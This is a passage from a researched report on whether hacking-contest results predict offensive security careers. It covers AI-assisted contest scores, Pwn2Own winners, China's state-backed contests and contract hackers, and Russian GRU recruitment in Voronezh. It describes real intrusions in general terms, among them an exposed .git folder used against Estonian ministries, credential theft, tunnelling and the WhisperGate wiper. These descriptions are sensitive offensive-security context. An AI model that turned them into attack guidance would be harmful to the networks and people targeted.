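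This supports the view that AI skill affects scores, but the study measured AI experience by how many security puzzles people said they had solved with AI. That count also reflects practice at security puzzles, so the result can't fully separate skill with AI from skill at the puzzles.

AI skill can make a contest score more or less useful for predicting job performance, depending on how much it helps on the job. Suppose security skill correlates 0.33 with job performance, the estimate for work samples, and a contest score is now the sum of security skill and AI skill, which vary equally and are unrelated. If AI skill did not correlate with performance, the score's correlation with performance would fall to 0.33/√2, or about 0.23. If AI skill correlated 0.14 with performance, the score would predict performance about as well as security skill alone, because (0.33 + 0.14)/√2 is about 0.33.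 With any stronger correlation, the AI-assisted score would be the better predictor.

That calculation counts the AI part of the score as something the player would bring to a job. Some of it may come from a subscription or a program that anyone can download. The former player at kabir.au argues that contests are not even a good measure of AI skill, because most of the software for coordinating agents is open source or easy to make with AI. Tang and colleagues also ran agents without human help on the same puzzles. The best agent would have placed second and used $96 in model fees, so an employer can buy that performance without hiring anyone.

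The employer needs to know how much a candidate adds to what an AI agent can do alone. To measure this, the employer could first run a good agent on a private hiring exercise, then give candidates the same agent and grade them on finding the vulnerabilities it missed and catching its false findings.

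## Competition champions who became vulnerability researchers

Vulnerability research overlaps with contests more than other offensive jobs do, so contest results should predict performance there if they predict it anywhere. Several champions have become famous for breaking browsers, phones and servers, and most of them won their contests before AI agents could solve hard puzzles. The evidence consists of individual careers and a few small counts, and nobody appears to have tracked the later careers of a whole team of champions.

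### Planted flaws and real ones

A binary exploitation puzzle is usually a small program that a player can read in a few hours. A researcher looking for a way into a current browser faces millions of lines of code, with no guarantee of finding a flaw. The browser maker's engineers and automated tools have already searched much of it. Choosing where to look is a large part of the job, and a researcher who chooses badly can spend months finding nothing.

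A single flaw also gives an attacker less than it would in a simple puzzle. Browsers handle web pages inside a sandbox, a part of the program with very few rights, so taking it over doesn't give access to the user's files. The attacker needs another flaw to escape the sandbox, and on a phone often one more to take over the operating system. The system also loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker may first have to find where code and data are. Organisers build some of these protections into hard puzzles, but leave a way past them.

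A researcher's results are much less certain when an exploit requires several flaws. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of finding each flaw within three months, and the chances are independent. The chance of completing an exploit that requires three flaws is 12.5%. A researcher who tried a new target every quarter would have a 59% chance of completing no exploits in a year. An employer who rated new researchers on their first year's exploits would partly be measuring luck.

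Luck plays a part in successes too. Help Net Security's *Teen exploits three 0-days to hack Chrome, earns $60K from Google* describes a 17-year-old, known only as Pinkie Pie, who in 2012 found three flaws in Chrome and wrote an exploit in a week and a half. He said he was lucky to find the way out of the sandbox early.

The best contests can differ greatly from this work. According to Georgia Tech, the 2026 DEF CON final included a programming language made of bird emoji and a puzzle about smuggling out data with patterns from the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Teams also had to protect a real browser, the 1994 version of Netscape Navigator. Such puzzles test how quickly people can master an unfamiliar system, which researchers also have to do, but they give less practice against the defences of a current phone.

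### Pwn2Own as a measure of the job

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays for working exploits against current products. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, organises it and reports the flaws to the products' makers. Contestants do most of the work beforehand. At the event, they draw lots for their turn and have a limited time to make the exploit work on stage. ZDI's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) specifies that the target phones run the latest software with every available update.

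Nobody plants flaws in Pwn2Own targets, so a target may go unexploited. In 2025, no contestant produced a working exploit for WhatsApp, although one came close. Contestants often succeed against other targets, though. Gibson (2026) reports in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* that the October 2026 event paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days. Exploits for a single phone, Google's Pixel 10, earned $560,000 of that, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*.

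*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists nine attempts on the last day of the May event. Five succeeded with new flaws, three worked but relied on at least one flaw that somebody had already reported or used, and one failed. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, gives less credit for a flaw it already knows about. At Pwn2Own and at work, researchers get little for finding a flaw that a rival has just reported, whereas any number of teams can solve the same CTF puzzle.

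The scoring also reflects how much an exploit matters. One attack on VMware ESXi, software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer, earned 20 points and $200,000. An attack that gave an ordinary Windows user more rights earned three points. The Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE won with 50.5 points and $505,000, about 39% of the prize money.

Someone who has won at Pwn2Own has already done what an employer would pay a vulnerability researcher to do. Pwn2Own results are therefore more useful as a measure of job performance to compare with CTF results than as another predictor. The measure is incomplete because contestants choose what to enter and may have better exploits that they report privately or sell elsewhere. ZDI also restricted entry in 2026 to people with at least $15,000 in lifetime earnings from ZDI, plus up to ten newcomers. A correlation between CTF rank and Pwn2Own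 results would be affected by range restriction, since nearly all contestants would already be proven researchers.

### Careers from contest to professional work

Jung Hoon Lee, who uses the name lokihardt, played for DEFKOR, the South Korean team that won the DEF CON final in August 2015. Five months earlier, he had been the top earner at Pwn2Own. SecurityWeek reports that he won $225,000 there for breaking into Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari. Softpedia's *Sponsors pay over half a million dollars in rewards* (2015) puts the event's total payout at $557,500, so Lee took about 40% of it. His Chrome exploit was around 2,000 lines long. He later joined Google's Project Zero and reported dozens of flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines.

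Richard Zhu played for Carnegie Mellon's team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), as a student. He won Pwn2Own's overall title, Master of Pwn, alone in 2018 and with Amat Cama in 2019 and 2020. At the 2019 event in Vancouver, the pair earned $375,000 of the $545,000 in prize money and won a Tesla by exploiting its browser, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019 Wrapping Up and Rolling Out* (2019). They faced less competition than earlier winners. Teams from major Chinese companies had dominated the contest until Beijing barred them from it, according to CyberScoop's *Richard Zhu*.

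Cheng-Da Tsai, known as Orange Tsai, captained HITCON, a Taiwanese team that came second at DEF CON in 2014 and 2017. HITB GSEC's *Orange Tsai Principal Security Researcher, DEVCORE* credits him with finding ways to run his own commands on systems belonging to Facebook, Uber, Apple, GitHub and others. Black Hat's *Orange Tsai* lists two Master of Pwn titles, in 2021 and 2022, and first place in an annual ranking of new web-hacking techniques for 2017 and 2018. He also won an industry award for the best server-side bug in 2019 and 2021. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026) records that he combined four logic flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser in May 2026.

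George Hotz won the DEF CON finals of 2013 and 2014 with PPP. He also won CSAW, New York University's contest, in 2013 while playing alone, which makes his ability easier to judge than that of most champions. SecurityWeek reports that in 2014 he earned $150,000 for a Chrome OS exploit at Pwnium, a contest Google held for its own products. Google then hired him for Project Zero, according to eTeknix's *Famous PlayStation Hacker ‘GeoHot’ Offered Top Security Job at Google*. He soon left the field, and in 2015 he founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems.

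PPP has produced companies as well as researchers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins 7th DEF CON Capture the Flag Title* (2023) names two of the team's founders, Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie, as founders of the security firm Theori. Two Theori researchers won $130,000 at Pwn2Own in 2024 for breaking out of a VMware virtual machine. PPP's faculty adviser, David Brumley, founded ForAllSecure with two of his graduate students, and in 2016 the company's program Mayhem won a US government contest for software that automatically finds, exploits and repairs flaws. These results reflect well on the team, but companies also hire people who never played for PPP, so their successes are weak evidence about any particular champion.

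A contest result can only predict later work, and Lee had already won at Pwn2Own before he won DEF CON. Hotz unlocked the iPhone in 2007 and broke the PlayStation 3's protections in 2010, years before his first DEF CON title. An employer who waited for either man's championship would have learned little from it. Zhu was winning prizes at Pwn2Own while he was still a student, so his contest play and his professional work developed together.

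Tsai's career best fits the idea that competition results predict professional success, since most of his awards came several years after HITCON finished second in 2014. But his specialty is web software, while DEF CON finals have mostly involved binary exploitation. He may have carried over a more general skill, such as understanding unfamiliar systems quickly.

He also had to learn things that CTFs don't teach. The first reason Tsai and Yang (2023) give for entering Pwn2Own, in their talk *From Zero to Hero*, is to learn which targets the industry cares about. A CTF player rarely has to think about that, because the organisers choose the target.

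### How many champions became top researchers

These people are well known because they succeeded, so their careers can't show how often champions succeed. Carnegie Mellon's announcement of its 2025 victory included a photograph of about 60 people. If all twelve teams in that final were that large, about 720 people took part, and the four people described above amount to less than 1% of that number. Other teams may be smaller, and many players return each year, but a full list of finalists since 2013 would still include many people whose careers nobody has written about.

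Few teams publish complete rosters, which limits any count of finalists' later careers. Georgia Tech names nine of its own people, eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, on Blue Water, the combined team that won in 2026. At least one of them, Yong Hwi Jin, had already exploited a major product. At Pwn2Own in 2020, Jin, Jungwon Lim and Insu Yun won $70,000 by combining six flaws to take over a Mac through Safari. Lim told Georgia Tech in 2025 that he had reached every DEF CON final since 2014.

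One in nine is a minimum, because the other eight may have reported flaws elsewhere or under a company's name, and most of them are at the start of their careers. All nine do research at a leading university and might have found important flaws without entering a contest, so the rate is less remarkable than it would be among security workers in general. A fair test would compare them with people in the same laboratories who don't compete.

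It is easier to count the Pwn2Own winners who have CTF records than the CTF champions who became vulnerability researchers, because Pwn2Own publishes its winners. The table covers Pwn2Own's main spring event, which moved from Vancouver to Berlin in 2025. A winner counts as having a CTF record if a named member or the firm has a public one.

| Year | Master of Pwn | CTF record |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Richard Zhu | PPP |
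| 2019 | Richard Zhu and Amat Cama | PPP (Zhu) |
| 2020 | Richard Zhu and Amat Cama | PPP (Zhu) |
| 2021 | Three-way tie: DEVCORE; "OV"; Daan Keuper and Thijs Alkemade | DEF CON finals (DEVCORE) |
| 2022 | STAR Labs | Members not checked |
| 2023 | Synacktiv | Members not checked |
| 2024 | Manfred Paul | RedRocket, a German team |
| 2025 | STAR Labs | Members not checked |
| 2026 | DEVCORE | DEF CON finals |

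Six of the nine events had a winner or joint winner with a contest record, but Zhu and DEVCORE account for five of the six. Three of the seven distinct winners had such a record, counting Zhu and Cama as one winner. Checking every member of STAR Labs and Synacktiv would probably raise that number. DEVCORE's entry rests on its record as a firm. Its *Awards history* lists second, third and fifth places in DEF CON finals from 2019 to 2021 alongside its Pwn2Own titles, but not which employees earned them.

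A complete count of winners would still not show how common contest experience is among researchers who don't win. If 30 of 1,000 vulnerability researchers do outstanding work, and 15 of those 30 have strong contest records, the value of contest success as a clue depends on how many of the 1,000 have such records. If 300 do, then 5% of them are outstanding, compared with 2.1% of the other researchers. Contest success would then be a useful clue, although 95% of the people who had it would not be outstanding. If 500 do, the rate is 3% in both groups, and contest success would not help identify outstanding researchers. Nobody has published the actual share of vulnerability researchers who have strong contest records.

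Some of the best researchers can't be placed in either group because they hide their names or never seek credit. According to eWeek, Pinkie Pie earned another $60,000 from Google later in 2012 and hid his real name because his employer had not approved his entry. A researcher called Gzob Qq twice earned $100,000 for exploits of Chrome OS. Either of them might be a DEF CON champion. Pedro Ribeiro, who won a Master of Pwn title in 2020 with Radek Domanski, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that many good hackers "stay in the shadows" and that he knew a lot of them were better than he and Domanski were.

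### Top researchers without contest records

Some well-known researchers came to the job by other routes. Charlie Miller won prizes at Pwn2Own every year from 2008 to 2011. He had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent five years at the US National Security Agency, and he isn't known for any capture-the-flag ranking. In 2019, Santiago Lopez, an Argentine teenager who taught himself from online tutorials and blogs, became the first person to earn $1 million through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, in which firms pay outsiders to report flaws. Either may have played capture-the-flag occasionally, but an employer who hired only top-ranked players would have missed both.

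Lopez's record also shows why a champion might do poorly at bug bounties. He had reported more than 1,600 flaws, so he earned an average of about $600 per flaw. Making a living that way requires checking many websites for fairly common mistakes and reporting them before anyone else does. The person who won $200,000 at Pwn2Own for one VMware exploit did very different work. Contests that give the most points for the rarest solutions favour people who enjoy hard problems, and such people may find searching for routine web flaws tedious. Tsai is good at both, but champions who earned little from bug bounties have no reason to announce it, and no public list includes them.

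The same lack of records makes it hard to compare vulnerability research with other offensive jobs. Software makers thank researchers by name, and Pwn2Own announces its winners, whereas clients keep red teams' reports confidential and governments hide their operators. Champions may seem to do best in vulnerability research partly because outsiders can see their work there. The overlap between competition tasks and vulnerability research is a better reason than this visible success to expect more transfer to that job. A researcher testing that expectation would need employers' ratings of red teamers and operators as well as lists of published flaws.

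## China's hacking contests and its state-backed intrusion teams

Governments hide their operators, but leaks, US indictments and anonymous investigators have exposed some of the people who break into networks for China. The Chinese state also sponsors many hacking contests, so researchers can check how far contest players and operators overlap. Their evidence, drawn from public records, leaked files and counts of reported software flaws, gives a fair idea of who does which job but includes no ratings of how well they do it.

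### Contests with ministries behind them

In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) count at least 129 hacking contests held in China since 2004, 54 of which recur annually. Of the annual contests, 51 are capture-the-flag events, in two, players exploit real products, and one combines both formats. The number of contests rose sharply after 2013, when Blue Lotus, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, became the first Chinese team to reach the DEF CON final. In 2018, China's internet regulator and its Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued a notice encouraging other ministries to promote contests. The notice also required hackers to apply for permission to compete abroad, and any vulnerabilities found at contests had to go to the authorities.

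A security ministry or the armed forces back several of the biggest events. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), listed in the table, is China's main civilian intelligence agency.

| Contest | State backer | Scale | Link to recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wangding Cup | Ministry of Public Security | At least 35,000 participants in its biggest year | The ministry looks there for candidates for a national talent programme |
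| Information Security Ironman Triathlon | MSS and Ministry of Education | More than 300 universities in 2024 | Semi-finalists go into a national talent database |
| CTFWar | A training base that the MSS helped set up | Six regional contests and a final | The website keeps profiles of users' skills and points |
| Qiang Wang Cup | A military university | 32 teams in each final | No formal scheme known |
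| Zhujian Cup | A university that does defence research | 200 students from 29 universities | Entrants fill in a political background check |

Most of the annual contests are much smaller and attract between a few hundred and 2,000 people. The ten largest together record more than 100,000 participants a year, but the researchers can't tell how many different people that represents, because a student who enters three contests is counted three times.

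The triathlon shows how a result can lead to a job. After the first one, in 2016, the organisers chose 90 students for a closed three-month training camp. The students then took an exam, and a committee recommended some of them to companies in a trade association. The committee knew much more about each student than a contest score, so even if every recruit had turned out well, only part of that success could be attributed to the contest. The talent database is harder to assess. Cary and Benincasa found so few mentions of it that they think it may be a private government list or a project that never got going.

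In a 2023 white paper produced under the guidance of China's Education Ministry, 63% of the institutions surveyed considered contests effective for training, and 75% of colleges paid students who did well. The first figure reflects only the institutions' opinion of contests as a teaching method. The payments give able students a reason to compete, which could make contests a better place to look for talent whether or not students learn much from them.

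The contests have kept changing since that study. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that contests that once targeted Teslas and Western security software now include Chinese electric cars, phones and computers among their targets. In November 2025, Xi'an Jiaotong University announced that its team had placed second of 238 in a Tencent Cloud contest in which teams built AI agents to carry out attacks without human help. A high rank in that contest is evidence that someone can build a good hacking agent, which is a different skill from breaking into a system by hand.

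### A few people account for many of the flaws

For the ETH Zurich report *From Vegas to Chengdu*, Benincasa (2024) studied who reports flaws to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android. The companies publicly thank people who report flaws, and he sorted thousands of these acknowledgements by the finder's employer. Chinese researchers accounted for 27% of the flaws reported between 2017 and 2023, although the Apple data stopped in January 2022.

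A handful of people had found a large share of these flaws. Benincasa's *From World Champions to State Assets* (2024) describes two of them. One, Yuki Chen, was a core member of 360 Vulcan, a team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, and accounted for nearly 70% of the flaws it reported to Microsoft. In 2020 he and some teammates left to found Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo 360's reports to Microsoft then fell sharply, while Cyber Kunlun's rose. Between 2021 and 2023, Cyber Kunlun produced over 40% of all Chinese reports to Microsoft, and Chen produced over 60% of those, or about a quarter of China's total.

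Zinuo Han specialised in Android. He and one colleague made nearly all the Android reports from 360 SRC, another Qihoo 360 team, and Han made more than half of the pair's reports. He left Qihoo 360 in 2019, worked briefly at Alibaba, and joined the phone maker OPPO in 2021. Qihoo 360's Android reports fell after he left, and OPPO's surged from 2022, largely because of him.

These moves help separate a person's ability from an employer's resources, which a team's contest rank can't do. Han's move does this more cleanly than Chen's, because Chen took colleagues with him. Counting reports is still a rough way to measure a researcher's work, since a minor flaw counts as much as one that gives an attacker access to every phone of a certain model.

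The evidence connects these people more firmly to their results than to contests. Chen led 360 Vulcan when it succeeded at Pwn2Own from 2015 to 2017, but that contest already required exploits for real products. His record therefore shows that someone who had found important flaws kept finding them. For Han, Benincasa mentions conference talks and praise from Google, but no contest wins. The data also begin with people who reported flaws, so they can't show how many contest winners never found any.

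Former members of the capture-the-flag team Blue Lotus founded two companies, Saining and StarCross, that supply vulnerabilities to a database run by China's Ministry of State Security. This suggests that members of a top team can go on to build useful research companies, but it doesn't show whether the former players find the flaws themselves.

### How a reported flaw reaches the state

Regulations that took effect in September 2021 require organisations doing business in China to report zero-days within 48 hours to a platform overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The reports are available to the Ministry of State Security, whose officers can study a flaw, and perhaps use it, before the software's maker has issued a fix.

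Descriptions of the rule differ on who has to report. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says that both companies and researchers must report flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. But a correction to Benincasa's article says that the 48-hour duty applies to organisations, not individual researchers. Cary and Benincasa say that, under a strict reading of the rule, someone who demonstrates a flaw at a contest should tell only the product's maker until a fix is public. They add that some researchers report to the state anyway out of fear.

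Chinese researchers have some reason to fear reporting flaws directly to a program's maintainers. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used by millions, and reported it directly to the software's maintainers. The authorities fined Alibaba Cloud and suspended an information-sharing arrangement with it.

The MSS also gets flaws through its own database. Companies join voluntarily and must submit a minimum number of flaws each year to keep their status. Chen has worked for Qihoo 360 and Cyber Kunlun, which are both top-tier suppliers. Benincasa thinks intelligence officers probably examine what Chen and Han find, but this is an inference from the rules and from their employers' ties to the ministry. Both men have also helped protect Western products by reporting flaws to the companies that make them. Chinese reports to Microsoft rose slightly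 after the new rule, from an average of 18 a month to 22.

*How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024) recounts that an iPhone exploit first shown at China's Tianfu Cup was later used in attacks on Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. China set up the Tianfu Cup in 2018, after it stopped its researchers from competing at Pwn2Own. Leaked messages from a government contractor describe a regular route for such exploits, in which security agencies collect flaws from the contest and send them to their provincial branches, which pass them on to contractors.

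### The hackers who use the exploits

Benincasa divides Chinese hackers roughly into two groups. Elite researchers win contests such as Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup and report flaws under their own names, and there is usually no clear evidence linking them to state operations. Contract hackers break into foreign networks for the security agencies and depend on those agencies for zero-days. According to Benincasa, known contract hackers haven't taken part in hacking competitions and don't generally report flaws for rewards.

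If this is right, contest success could predict who will supply good exploits but not who will be a good operator. An operator who receives a working exploit doesn't have to find the flaw, and ordinary contests test very little of what the operator does after breaking in.

Teams drawn from Chinese universities and Tencent won the DEF CON finals in 2020 and 2021. Those wins are a reason to expect China to have a good supply of exploits, but they are poor evidence of how well its operators stay hidden. A country with no contest champions could also run capable operations by buying exploits or using known flaws its targets had not fixed.

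However, the division of labour doesn't show that champions would make bad operators, or that operators would do badly in contests. Benincasa says the absence of contract hackers from contests could mean they are less skilled at attacking Apple, Google and Microsoft products, but he calls the evidence for this "rather thin". Operators also have a reason to avoid publicity. Contest teams often list members only by nickname, so some operators may have competed without anyone identifying them.

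Some champions may refuse to do intrusion work. Qidan He, who became famous at Pwn2Own, lost his job as head of security at the online retailer Pinduoduo after declining to carry out hacking attacks for it, and other prominent Chinese hackers publicly supported him. Nobody knows how many of them would also refuse to hack for the state. If many would, few champions would become operators, even if they would be excellent at the job.

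Age is another explanation for the gap between contest players and state contractors. RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem*, a 2025 commentary by Benincasa, follows people who learned to hack in the 1990s and 2000s, often by probing real targets. Capture-the-flag contests caught on in China only in the early 2010s, so this generation could hardly have built up a contest record first. Some now run companies that the US government has accused of hacking for the Chinese state. Their careers show that people can reach this work without contests, though they may well have had the skills that contests reward. Several younger founders led university contest teams before starting firms that build on their offensive skills, so the gap may narrow as the older generation retires.

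One Chinese contest may come much closer to testing operators. Before the Zhujian Cup, held over the New Year's Eve weekend of 2023, students had to promise not to disrupt the systems they attacked, and to help delete the data they took and remove any backdoors they installed. They also accepted legal responsibility for leaks that harmed the country. These promises would make little sense on an ordinary contest network, which organisers can erase afterwards. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students attacked a real intelligence target, but say they have no conclusive proof. If they are right, the organisers could watch how students behaved inside a live network, and learn much more about them as future operators than they could from counting flags. No participant has published an account of the event.

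### Recruiting at Hainan University and i-Soon

Intrusion teams recruit at some contests. The best-known example is APT40, a hacking group that investigators connect to the MSS's branch on the island of Hainan. In a summary of their conference talk *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, Cary and Benincasa say that APT40 used contests at Hainan University to recruit hackers and to obtain vulnerabilities for its operations.

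This claim comes from Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that publishes the names of alleged Chinese state hackers. SC Media's *APT40 hacking group linked to 13 alleged front companies in Hainan, China* reports that Intrusion Truth identified 13 supposed technology companies as fronts for APT40. The companies advertised for penetration testers and programmers, in one case for people with "a track record of sharing hacking exploits". In *Hainan Xiandun Technology Company is APT40*, Intrusion Truth says that the companies also hired linguists to help with attacks and translate stolen material, and that a "Mr Gu" supplied the academic links. According to Benincasa, a professor in the university's information security department helped the companies recruit, and one of them operated from the university library. The group's anonymity is a reason for some caution, but the US Justice Department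 later brought charges over APT40.

The Hainan case is compatible with Benincasa's division of labour if the contract hackers he describes mostly stayed away from the elite contests. A recruiter at a university contest doesn't need a champion and may be satisfied with students who can do basic attacks, live nearby and want a job. The contest was also useful because a vulnerability that a student found there would have value even if the student never became a good operator. No public data compare the job performance of high- and low-scoring recruits.

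More is known about i-Soon, a Shanghai company that spied for Chinese government agencies. In February 2024, someone put many of its files and chat logs online. They cover eight years of contracts and show that the company targeted at least 20 foreign governments and territories. They also show that i-Soon created a contest, the Anxun Cup, to attract skilled people and built a capture-the-flag platform to train its staff.

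i-Soon was also the main sponsor of the 2023 WMCTF, a contest organised by the team W&M. Members of W&M had played in that year's DEF CON final as part of an international team. The contest's website says that none of W&M's members work for i-Soon, which Benincasa could not verify. A company can sponsor a contest to advertise itself without hiring any of the players.

The leaked files indicate that i-Soon's employees could exploit flaws in Microsoft, Google and Apple products. The company sold access to victims' networks, stolen data and intelligence reports, and it sometimes broke into a target on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. But its chief executive discussed whether i-Soon could get vulnerabilities from the Tianfu Cup, which a firm with plenty of its own zero-days would have needed less. i-Soon therefore seems to have been able to run intrusions without matching the best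 researchers at finding new flaws. These facts describe the company as a whole, so they don't show whether people it met through contests did better than its other employees.

Integrity Tech, another Chinese security company, may be able to test whether contest scores predict performance in intrusion work. It provides the cyber ranges, or simulated networks, for at least 26 of China's recurring contests, and Cary and Benincasa say that such ranges store data on how players perform. In September 2024, the FBI said it had taken control of a network of hijacked devices that the company ran in connection with a state-linked hacking group. If Integrity Tech has hired contest players for this kind of work, it could compare their contest scores with their later performance, though it would have reason not to publish the results.

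### Two prizewinners and Salt Typhoon

One link between a contest and a state intrusion involves Salt Typhoon, a campaign that breached more than 80 telecommunications companies worldwide. The hackers intercepted unencrypted calls and texts, including some from US presidential candidates. They also got into the systems phone companies use for lawful wiretaps.

SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice* identifies Yu Yang and Qiu Daibing, two owners of companies connected to the campaign, as former student prizewinners. Company records list Yu as the owner of 55% of Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Qiu as the owner of the other 45%. Yu also owns half of Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. The United States and its allies named both companies in a joint security advisory. In 2012, the same two names appeared among the winners of the Cisco Network Academy Cup, on different teams from Southwest Petroleum University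 in Sichuan. Yu's team came second in the province, while Qiu's took first prize there and then finished third nationally.

A shared name could be a coincidence, so SentinelOne checked how common the names are. Yu Yang is so common that a match is weak evidence. But only 0.27% of Chinese people have the surname Qiu, and 0.000845% have the given name Daibing. If the two are independent, about 32 of China's 1.4 billion people are named Qiu Daibing. SentinelOne puts the number at 3,194, apparently because it multiplied the percentages incorrectly, so its evidence is stronger than the company claims.

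Other details support the match. The university is in the same province as one of the companies, and the two men filed patents together. A LinkedIn profile for Qiu Daibing lists the university and an employer whose name partly matches that of Yu's second company. SentinelOne concludes that the owners are "almost certainly" the prizewinners, which seems reasonable.

The two men's roles in the campaign are less clear. SentinelOne says they hacked the telecommunications companies through their firms, but its evidence mostly concerns shareholdings and patents. An owner might be a gifted hacker, or might win the contracts and manage gifted hackers. The number of companies breached is therefore a poor measure of either man's own skill.

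The cup also differed from an ordinary capture-the-flag contest because it tested what students learn at Cisco's academy about how the company's networking equipment works. The academy's courses covered some of the products that Salt Typhoon later exploited, so the training may have been useful to an operator in a way that a cryptography puzzle would not. SentinelOne suggests that some offensive teams should send their own staff on similar courses.

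SentinelOne also recommends that employers ask candidates to demonstrate their technical skills. China's Education Ministry gave the university's computer science programme its lowest rating, C-, so a recruiter who relied on the university's reputation might have overlooked both men. The recommendation is sensible, but the research on work samples supports it much better than this case does.

More than 200,000 people in China have taken the academy's courses, and SentinelOne says the vast majority don't go on to attack Cisco's products. To test whether prizewinners are unusually likely to become state hackers, we would need to know how many students won prizes and how many became state hackers, but nobody has published either number. Suppose 1,000 students won prizes and 200 became state hackers. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about one prizewinner among the hackers, and there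 would be a 26% chance of finding two or more. If only 20 students became state hackers, that chance would fall to about 0.5%, and two prizewinners would be good evidence of a link. Yu and Qiu also went to the same university and into business together, so they can't be treated as two independent cases.

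## The Russian military intelligence unit that recruited at a student contest

Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, is best known for sabotage and poisonings, including the attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. It also has a hacking team, some of whose members came from a student contest in the Russian city of Voronezh. This case is better documented than the Chinese ones, because journalists have traced the recruitment and several governments have described the operations that followed. But nobody has published the recruits' contest scores, so the case can't show whether the best players became the best operators.

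### A contest for beginners

According to *Hidden Bear* (2025), an investigation by The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, the unit began looking for young hackers in mid-2019. Freelancers had become expensive, and the unit couldn't always promise criminals immunity in return for their help. The scouts were Timur "Tim" Stigal, a blogger and hacker who had started the team, and Roman Puntus, the officer who oversaw it. One of their trips to Voronezh coincided with the city's first capture-the-flag contest, a two-day event for about 100 students from eight universities. The Insider concludes from phone records that they recruited their first students in early 2020. In 2024, Western officials told WIRED magazine that several members of the team had played in such contests and that the unit may have found them there.

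The Insider doesn't name the contest, but its description fits VrnCTF, which CTFtime lists as the first CTF in Voronezh. The first VrnCTF seems to have taken place in early 2019, before the unit started looking, so the dates don't quite match. The second took place on 8 and 9 February 2020, about when the recruiting happened. Voronezh State University's *Programming and computer security competitions VrnCTF at the Faculty of Computer Sciences* (2020) reports more than 150 attendees. The scouts may have gone to either event or both.

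The Insider says the contest covered cryptography, digital forensics, website vulnerabilities and open-source intelligence (finding information in public sources). Voronezh State University (2022) gives almost the same list for a later edition, a Jeopardy-style contest that awarded a point for each correct answer. The puzzles were probably easy. In an undated memo to players, *Памятка участникам соревнований по компьютерной безопасности VrnCTF*, the organisers say that the contest is aimed at beginners, that web puzzles need no specialised tools and that most open-source puzzles need only a search engine. A contest like this can identify students with some aptitude, but it can't show much about who could find a new flaw in a browser.

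The scouts had other ways to learn about some of the players. The Air Force Academy in Voronezh helped organise the contest, and its team came second in February 2020. The unit's first recruit, 22-year-old Vitaly Shevchenko, was a student at the academy, so officers could have asked his instructors about him. In 2023, the top three online teams all came from military or security-service academies, according to Voronezh State University's *Open competition in programming and computer security VrnCTF'23* (2023). Matasano's challenges had reached people whom a CV filter would have rejected, whereas this contest partly served to let the Russian armed forces assess their own students.

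### From Voronezh to Estonia and Ukraine

In November 2020, less than a year after the recruiting began, the team attacked the web servers of three Estonian ministries. Estonian investigators suspect Shevchenko, another recruit called Nikolay Korchagin, and their superior, Colonel Yuri Denisov. According to the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), quoted in *Inside the Fourth EU Cyber Sanctions Package* (Soesanto, 2025), the attackers scanned the servers, found a vulnerability through a .git folder that had accidentally been left public, and uploaded malicious code. Programmers use .git folders, which can contain a website's source code, to track changes to the site. Looking for one is a common step in beginners' web puzzles, so this part of the operation was close to what contests teach.

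After that, the attackers got into other government servers in one case, but couldn't get past the web server in the other two. RIA's *Russian intelligence ramps up cyber pressure on the West* reports that they took 350 gigabytes of data, including strategic documents and correspondence with businesses. They also accessed personal information on around 10,000 people infected with COVID-19, but no state secrets. The investigation began when a ministry employee noticed a computer behaving strangely.

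Two of the three attacks stalled at the step from the first machine into the rest of the network, which ordinary contests seldom test. But three cases are too few to show that the recruits' training was to blame, and Estonia may have kept those servers well separated.

By 2022, the team was doing much more than solving web puzzles. *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory by the FBI, CISA, NSA and agencies from other countries, describes how the hackers stole passwords from Windows computers, used them to move around victims' networks, and hid their traffic inside other connections. In one intrusion they used the same tunnelling tool for 30 days. The FBI believes the hackers are junior officers who are building their skills by carrying out operations, which would mean they learned much of an operator's work on the job.

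They did nearly all of this with other people's tools. The agencies found that the team downloaded exploit scripts from GitHub and got into networks through five known flaws in security cameras, a firewall and Confluence (a program companies use for shared documents). The agencies don't credit the team with any zero-days. This fits what a beginners' contest would select for, but the recruits may have been capable of more, since a team that can get in through a forgotten folder has no reason to use up a zero-day. Public tools also help hide who is responsible, and the agencies warn that the team's methods overlap with those of other groups.

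Outsiders also did some of the work. The FBI says the team relies on criminals. Microsoft, which calls the group Cadet Blizzard, says at least one Russian company supported it, including during its best-known attack. This makes it hard to credit any particular success to the students from Voronezh.

### Conflicting accounts

That attack took place in Ukraine in January 2022, a month before the Russian invasion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* summarises an indictment alleging that Denisov, four lieutenants and a civilian sent a program called WhisperGate to dozens of Ukrainian government systems. The program looked like ransomware but was meant to destroy the computers it reached. The Insider reports that the hackers also posted messages on Ukrainian websites claiming to have destroyed all the organisations' data. According to the Ukrainian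 authorities, the hackers were bluffing and had not caused significant damage.

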